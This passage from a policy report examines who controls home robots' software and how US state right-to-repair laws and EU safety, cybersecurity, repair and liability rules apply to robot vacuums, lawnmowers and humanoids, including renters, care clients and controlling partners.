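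Neato's owners regained these functions only because they could point their vacuums at a different server. Owners of a robot that accepted only the manufacturer's server and signature would have lost them permanently after the same closure. A binding record would also fail if it depended on the manufacturer's servers, so manufacturers should have to design both the record and the owner's key to work without those servers.

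The sale of a manufacturer causes a problem that is harder to notice. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its products. iRobot still had 42% of the American market for robot vacuums and said the change wouldn't affect existing products, according to Fortune's *Roomba parent company iRobot files for bankruptcy* (2025). The Body Problem objects that iRobot has stored detailed maps of customers' homes since 2018, and that control of the maps has passed to a company the customers never chose.

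There is no public evidence that Picea has misused the maps. But the buyer of a robot company would normally get its signing keys too, and a signature check can't show that a different company now controls the key. Owners should at least get notice of the change and a chance to disconnect the robot before the next update.

### When the owner isn't the person at risk

The Body Problem argues that a robot's owner should be able to verify its software, confirm that nobody has altered it remotely without consent, and run it without a network. Its reason is that people should have authority over the forces in their own space. This works well for an owner who lives alone with the robot, but in many homes the robot also moves around someone who doesn't own it.

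| | Manufacturer's key only | Owner's key with a visible notice | Owner Override | Binding record kept in the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rented robot** | Renter can't change it | Rental company would probably hold the key | Company could hide its changes from the renter | Renter can see what the company changed |
| **Controlling partner owns it** | Doesn't prevent spying through normal settings | Reveals new software, but not new settings | Partner can hide new software | Helps if the victim can read it safely |
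| **Care agency's robot** | Agency can't install its own software | Patient may not understand the notice | Agency could mislead patients and families | Relatives or inspectors can check it |
| **Second-hand robot** | Protects the buyer if the key check works | Buyer can see whose software is running | Seller could mislead the buyer before the sale | Buyer can see earlier changes |

Schoen gave the override to whoever owns the computer, so that an employer could still control what its staff run on office machines. By the same logic, a company that rents out a robot such as NEO would get the override instead of the family renting it. The company has a fair claim to stop renters from installing their own software on an expensive machine it has to rent out again, but no comparable claim to hide what it changed while the robot was in their home. The right to read the record should therefore belong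 to whoever lives with the robot.

Giese warned that a previous owner could have installed malicious software on a second-hand robot vacuum. More or less the only way for the buyer to be sure is to root it again, which most buyers can't do. Even an honest sale can cause problems, because a vacuum with Valetudo no longer works with the manufacturer's app. Sellers, in turn, may leave personal data on the devices they sell. Giese once bought 86 used Amazon smart speakers to see what data he could recover from their memory. A good transfer would erase the seller's maps, recordings and accounts but keep the history of changes to the robot.

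A care agency that lends robots to older people has good reasons to control the software, since it needs every robot to behave predictably and may want a slower walking speed than the manufacturer sets. But the clients, rather than the agency, live with the robots' cameras. The agency has an especially weak claim to hide changes because its clients depend on it. A client with dementia may not be able to question a change, so a relative or an inspector should be able to read the record of changes for them.

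The hardest case is a controlling partner who owns the robot and holds the main account. They can watch another person through ordinary settings without altering any software, so a signature check wouldn't detect this. A binding record could reveal it, but only if the victim can read the record without the partner's account. Reading it shouldn't create an entry or send an alert, because the partner might retaliate.

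The record could also harm the victim. If it listed every time someone switched off the microphone, the partner could see when the victim had tried to get some privacy. Robots should therefore have a physical camera shutter and a microphone switch that leave no trace in the record. The record should show when somebody turns surveillance on but need not show who turned it off.

Knowing about a change is of limited use to an occupant who can't act on it. The man in Minnesota could switch off his vacuum and leave it in the garage because it was his. A lodger or a patient may not feel free to do that with someone else's robot, and a humanoid is harder to carry away. Every home robot should have a stop button that any occupant can use and that no owner, manufacturer or technician can disable through software. Yarbo's mowers did not meet that standard, because an outsider could undo their emergency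 stop.

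## What repair law and security law require of home robots

Repair law and security law rarely conflict over home robots, mainly because repair law is limited. American repair statutes excuse manufacturers from sharing many security tools, and the European Union's duty to repair does not yet cover robots. EU safety and security laws will soon require some robots to record changes to their software, but they contain few rules on who in the household may read the record.

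### Which American laws reach a robot

Thirteen states had repair statutes by July 2026, according to *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Nine of them cover consumer electronics or digital equipment, and the other four cover only cars or wheelchairs. Whether a statute covers a robot usually depends on a general definition of covered products and a long list of exemptions.

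Three state right-to-repair measures define the products they cover broadly enough to include practically every home robot. The Minnesota Legislature's *Digital Fair Repair* covers any hardware product that needs digital electronics to work, as long as the manufacturer supplies authorised repairers with tools, parts or documentation. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2963* and the Kansas Legislature's *Kansas digital right-to-repair act* (2026) use similar wording for consumer products with a wholesale price of at least $50.

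Many home robots fall under exemptions in state right-to-repair laws. New York exempts home appliances with digital electronics inside, and its list of examples is open-ended, so a robot vacuum probably counts. The New York State Senate's *S. 4655* (2025), introduced that February, would delete the exemption, but Faegre Drinker still listed the exemption in July 2026. Texas and Kansas also exempt home appliances, but Texas still covers small stand-alone ones, which should include robot vacuums. Kansas has no such exception. A humanoid robot that loads the dishwasher may or may not count as a home appliance.

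The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) is clearer because it mentions vacuums among the household products whose digital parts can hinder repair, and its definition has no exemption for appliances.

Oregon's repair law, *SB 1596* (2024), is the most confusing. One exclusion, apparently aimed at engines and off-road machines, also covers equipment that runs on "another power source, including an electric battery". Read literally, this would exclude almost every portable device, and legislators can't have wanted that in a law on consumer electronics. The Repair Association, a campaign group, appears to count robots among the products the law covers.

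The table shows how six of the laws probably apply, though a court could read several of them differently.

| State | Robot vacuum | Robot lawnmower | Humanoid that only its maker repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colorado** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Kansas** | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Minnesota** | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| **Oregon** | Covered, unless battery power excludes it | Exempt | Covered, unless battery power excludes it |
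| **Texas** | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| **Washington** | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

The last column matters most for a robot like NEO, since 1X plans to have its own team service it. In Minnesota and Washington, a manufacturer with no outside repair partners counts as its own authorised repairer, so it has to share what its staff use. Texas and Kansas exempt parts and tools that a manufacturer keeps for repairs done only in-house. This exemption rewards the most closed manufacturers, because a company that does all its own repairs has to share nothing with independent repairers, while a competitor that trains local shops has to share with everyone.

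A robot's job can also exempt it from repair law. Washington, Texas and Colorado exempt intrusion detection equipment that comes with a monitoring service, so a humanoid sold with a home security subscription might be exempt. Oregon excludes products made for diagnosis or monitoring where a licensed professional provides health care at home, so an older person's care robot could be harder to get repaired than the same machine in a neighbor's home.

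Some state repair laws protect people who rent a product as well as those who own it. Minnesota, Oregon and Washington define an owner to include someone who leases the product, and Kansas includes anyone in lawful possession of it. A family renting a robot from 1X by the month could therefore ask for repair materials in those states if the law covered the robot. Texas law protects only people who own the equipment.

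The newest laws also exclude older products. The Texas act took effect on 1 September 2026 but covers only equipment first offered for sale in the state from that day, and manufacturers have a year from the first sale to comply. The Kansas law sets the same limits from 1 July 2027. If a pre-order counts as an offer for sale, the Texas act may not cover NEO, because its pre-orders opened before the act took effect.

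Owners can do little by themselves if a manufacturer refuses to comply. In Texas, Kansas and Washington, only the attorney general can enforce the state's repair law, and in Texas and Kansas a manufacturer first gets 30 days to fix the violation. Penalties range from $500 per violation in New York to as much as $25,000 in Minnesota, according to Faegre Drinker. Kansas can only ask a court to order compliance.

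### How much security excuses

Under Minnesota's cybersecurity exemption, a manufacturer need not share parts, documentation or tools related to cybersecurity unless a repair requires them. Even then, it may withhold anything that could reasonably be used to compromise cybersecurity, or that could expose trade secrets or identifiable personal information in its possession.

A calibration tool that only moves a robot's joints should not qualify for the exemption, but one that also gives root access very likely would. The exemption therefore favours manufacturers whose service tools give more access than a repair needs, because they can withhold those tools, while a manufacturer that builds a restricted tool has to share it. Minnesota could remove this incentive by requiring a manufacturer that withholds a tool to offer a restricted version.

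The campaign group SecuRepairs warned that a broad reading of the exemption could let manufacturers treat anything from software updates to administrator passwords as helpful to hackers. The group expected the state's attorney general to read it more sensibly.

Texas law gives manufacturers a broader exemption than Minnesota's. They never have to supply anything that would bypass a product's security locks or disable its other security functions. Replacing a robot's main computer will often involve such a function, because the robot has to accept the new computer's keys. An independent technician in Texas could therefore have a legal right to buy the computer but not the tool needed to make it work.

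Texas and Kansas also excuse manufacturers from helping with repairs that could threaten someone's life or health. Humanoid makers will probably rely on this, since a badly calibrated arm can hurt people. But they have to give physical evidence of the threat to the consumer or to whoever enforces the act. Test results from a wrongly calibrated leg might be enough, but a general warning about strangers in the home would not. This requirement is a sensible test of the safety argument, and the FTC would have had better data for its 2021 report if manufacturers had faced it earlier.

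A manufacturer in either state can also refund the original buyer instead of supplying parts. A refund could be cheap for an old robot vacuum but expensive for a $20,000 humanoid, and it doesn't help a second-hand buyer.

### Parts pairing and approved tools

Oregon, Washington and Colorado ban parts pairing that blocks a working replacement part, even one the manufacturer hasn't approved. They also ban using pairing to reduce a product's performance or to show misleading warnings about unidentified parts. The bans apply only to products first made and sold after 1 January 2025 in Oregon, and after 1 January 2026 in the other two states.

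The exceptions suggest that legislators had phones in mind. Washington and Colorado allow pairing for stand-alone biometric components, such as fingerprint readers. Oregon allows pairing to be used to limit a battery that overheats. None of the three states makes an exception for a camera that films bedrooms or a motor that could injure a child, so a robot maker apparently cannot use pairing to reject either part if it works properly.

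A signature check on firmware examines software rather than a part's serial number, so a robot could probably still refuse altered code on its main computer. It is less clear whether the robot could reject another company's joint because the joint's firmware lacks the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer would call this a security check, the repairer would call it pairing, and the wording of the bans doesn't settle which it is.

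The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) handles tamper evidence best because it expressly lets manufacturers use parts pairing to record, catalogue and display information about repairs. A robot in Colorado can notify its household that someone has replaced the head camera, as long as the camera still works. Oregon and Washington probably also allow accurate notices, since they ban only misleading ones, but Colorado's law gives manufacturers more certainty.

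State laws differ on whether a manufacturer can make repairers sign in. Texas and Kansas let manufacturers require remote authorisation before anyone uses a part or tool, so recorded access would be lawful there. Minnesota bars manufacturers from requiring that a tool be registered or approved before it works. Making each technician sign in might break that rule, unless the manufacturer could have withheld the tool anyway. Legislators wrote the rule to stop manufacturers from obstructing repairs, but it could also prevent recorded access, a compromise that would make open repair safer.

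Oregon comes closest to licensing repairers. Owners need no certification, but an independent business has a right to repair materials only if it holds one showing that it can do the work safely and securely. The law lists certifications for wireless devices, computers and appliances as examples, and accepts others that the manufacturer recognises. None of the three examples is specific to robots, so a technician could qualify with a computer certificate and no experience of calibrating a robot's leg.

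### What repair customers must hear

Washington requires every repair business, authorised or independent, to give customers a privacy notice before accepting a product. The notice must:

- describe the steps the business takes to protect the customer's privacy, or admit that it takes none;
- recommend precautions, such as backing up and wiping data, sharing only the passwords the job needs and signing out of sensitive accounts;
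- explain the customer's legal rights, including protection against "electronic data tampering" and "computer trespass".

An independent business must also say whether it uses second-hand parts or parts from another supplier. Oregon requires a similar notice, which must also cover any safety concerns about the parts.

These notices would be an improvement, since none of the Canadian repair businesses that the Guelph researchers approached displayed one. But a business that takes no precautions can comply by saying that it takes none. Some of the advice also assumes that the device still works, and an owner can't wipe a robot whose main computer has failed.

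Colorado requires only independent repairers to give notice of their status and the source of their parts. Washington's rule, which also covers authorised technicians, makes more sense because there is little evidence that they behave better than independent ones.

American repair law requires notice to customers before a repair, but it does not require that they receive a record afterwards of what the technician changed.

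### Wheelchairs and tractors

Powered wheelchairs resemble home robots more than any other product that repair law covers by name. They have motors, batteries and firmware, they move around the home, and a fault can injure the person using them. Yet legislators have required broader repair access for wheelchairs than for ordinary electronics.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Powered Wheelchairs* (2022) has required wheelchair makers since January 2023 to give owners and independent repairers parts, firmware, embedded software and tools. Makers must also provide the means to reset an electronic security lock after a repair, which they may do through a "secure release system". The state's 2024 act kept that duty for wheelchairs and farm equipment but expressly excluded other digital products, so a Colorado technician can demand the means to reset a wheelchair's lock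 but not a robot vacuum's.

Maryland's 2025 wheelchair law requires software tools to work without an internet connection or the manufacturer's authorisation. In Nevada, manufacturers may offer training but may not require it before granting access. Long waits for repairs are the likely reason for these rules. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5680* (2025) cites a survey in which most wheelchair users had waited at least four weeks for repairs, and often seven or more.

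Wheelchairs weaken the claim that a machine which can hurt people has to stay closed, but they are only a partial precedent for robots. The user normally steers a wheelchair, and it doesn't usually carry cameras or move on its own, so a dishonest technician gains much less from access to it. Colorado's secure release system would suit robots better than Maryland's rule because it allows checks on who is asking.

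Another model is the July 2026 settlement of an antitrust case that the FTC and several states brought against the tractor maker Deere. Deere agreed to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years. Faegre Drinker reports that Deere must provide them with any new tool once more than half of its dealers have it. In April, Deere had agreed to pay $99 million to settle a related class action, but that settlement still faced an objection in July.

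Equal access is easy to check when a company has hundreds of dealers to compare with. It would mean little for a humanoid maker with no dealers, unless access were compared with that of the maker's own staff.

### Europe's rules on recording changes

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closest to requiring tamper-evidence. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027. A machine must protect its safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. It must be able to show, at any time and in an accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

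The requirement to record changes suits home robots well because the machine doesn't have to judge whether a change was honest. People can argue about that afterwards, using the record. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must remain available for five years after each upload. The log's stated purpose is to let national authorities check that the machine complies. The owner has no clear right to read it, and a lodger has an even weaker claim.

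Some home robots will fall outside these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are already covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, which probably excludes any robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. Lawnmowers have traditionally counted as machinery. A humanoid could be classed either way, because it does housework such as folding laundry but is far more dangerous than a vacuum. Classing it as a household appliance would be odd, because that would exempt it from the EU's best rule on tampering.

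The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) should cover nearly all connected home robots, including vacuums. Its main duties apply to products sold from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Updates should install automatically by default where appropriate, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers also need a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, so a company selling in Europe could no longer dismiss such reports as Hypershell did.

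The act requires a product to protect its programs, commands and settings against changes that the user hasn't authorised, which is very close to this report's definition of tampering. The act therefore doesn't require manufacturers to lock owners out. A robot that accepted software signed with the owner's own key, as some Android phones do, could comply if its other protections were good enough, but the act doesn't require manufacturers to allow this.

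Products must also record relevant security activity, including access to data and changes to it, but the user can opt out. That protects an owner who lives alone, but in a shared home, a controlling partner with the main account could turn the recording off. The machinery rules contain no similar opt-out for evidence of interventions, so a robot covered by both laws would still have to keep that evidence.

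### Europe's repair duty stops short of robots

The Right to Repair Directive (2024/1799), which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain products for a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has ended. These products include washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, tumble dryers, televisions and other displays, phones, tablets and vacuum cleaners, but not humanoids, robot dogs or lawnmowers.

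The directive's product list includes vacuum cleaners, but only as far as a 2013 design regulation sets repair requirements for them. That regulation excludes robot and battery-operated vacuums, so the directive doesn't cover them. This could change, because the European Commission can update the list as it adopts new design rules.

For the products on the list, manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. They also can't obstruct independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet legal requirements. If robots were added to the list, manufacturers would surely cite the Cyber Resilience Act as a legitimate reason for their locks. They would have a good case for locks that check firmware signatures, but not for locks that reject a genuine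 second-hand battery.

Home robots do qualify for one benefit, a one-year extension of the seller's legal guarantee when the consumer chooses repair over replacement, because the extension applies to consumer goods in general.

### Who answers for a repaired robot

American repair statutes mostly protect manufacturers from liability for other people's mistakes. In Minnesota, a manufacturer isn't liable for injury or damage that results from an independent repair. Texas extends this protection to privacy breaches connected with the repair. Oregon also protects manufacturers, but keeps them strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for defects in design or manufacture to the extent that state law already provides. Washington also preserves responsibility for such defects, but its clause covers only damage to the product, not injuries to people.

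Oregon's version is the fairest. If a robot's arm has a design fault that becomes dangerous only after a motor replacement, the manufacturer shouldn't escape responsibility because an independent technician did the work. A manufacturer could use Minnesota's wording to try to avoid that responsibility.

Independent repair doesn't normally end a warranty. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains that under federal law, a manufacturer can't make warranty coverage depend on using its own parts or service unless it provides them free. The firm advises companies to refuse a claim only when they have documented proof that the outside part or repair caused the damage. A reliable repair record would help an honest owner as much as the manufacturer.

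The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective. A manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to supply those needed to keep the product safe. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer might therefore have to pay for an injury that resulted from a technician's secret login if a security defect had made the tampering possible.

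Responsibility can move to a repairer who makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control. The definition varies between the EU laws:

| EU law | When a change is substantial | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Machinery Regulation** | The manufacturer didn't plan for it, and it adds a hazard or risk that requires new protective measures | The modifier takes on a manufacturer's duties, except for a private user changing their own machine |
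| **Cyber Resilience Act** | It affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose | The modifier takes on a manufacturer's duties if they then make the product available on the market |
| **Product Liability Directive** | Product safety law counts it as substantial or, if no such rule applies, it makes an unforeseen change that increases the danger | The modifier can be liable as a manufacturer if they then put the product on the market or into service |

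Ordinary repairs don't normally meet any of these tests. A technician who replaces a part with an identical one and restores the robot's original functions is still a repairer. A security update that reduces risk without changing the robot's purpose isn't a substantial modification either.

### A humanoid with a new controller

Suppose a household humanoid goes on sale in 2028, after all these laws have taken effect. Its main controller later fails, and the owner hires an independent technician, who fits a second-hand controller of the same model and installs the manufacturer's latest software.

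In Washington, the manufacturer would have to provide the manuals and software tools for the job, and could not use parts pairing to block the controller. The technician would have to give the owner the privacy notice and tell them that the controller was second-hand. In Texas, a manufacturer that did all its own repairs would have no obligations to the technician.

In the EU, the manufacturer would have to keep supplying security updates during the support period, but the repair directive wouldn't require it to sell the technician a controller or a tool. The technician might therefore be allowed to do the repair but unable to finish it. None of the four EU laws has an equivalent of Washington's notice, although general data protection law still limits what the workshop may do with the family's recordings.

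| | Washington | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Help for the technician** | Parts, tools and manuals that the manufacturer still has | No general duty for humanoids |
| **Notice to the owner** | Privacy notice and source of parts | No specific repair notice |
| **Record of the new software** | None required | Required if the machinery rules apply; otherwise the user may be able to opt out |
| **Careless installation** | Technician, under general state law | Technician, under national law |
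| **Defect in the original design** | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

If a technician installs altered software that makes a robot walk faster, American manufacturers don't have to help, because the state laws cover repairs but not modifications. In the EU, the change could well count as a substantial modification, particularly if the robot then needed new protection to stop safely. The technician might have to repeat the manufacturer's safety assessment, which few small workshops could afford.

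Even then, it is unclear whether the technician would be liable as a manufacturer for an injury. The Product Liability Directive treats someone who modifies a product as its manufacturer only if they then put it on the market or into service. Returning a robot to its owner doesn't clearly count as either. If it doesn't count, the injured person would have to rely on national law and probably prove that the technician was careless.

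A secret login would be easier to classify, since unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Washington and throughout the EU, but the login would be hard to discover. The American repair laws don't require the robot to record it or anyone to check the accounts after the repair. The Cyber Resilience Act should lead to a record of the change, but it doesn't require the technician to show that record to the owner, or the owner to show it to anyone else in the home.

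The statutes also don't address the old controller, which may still hold data that the owner couldn't erase. Washington's notice would tell the owner to erase data before the repair, but the act doesn't require the technician to return or destroy the part.
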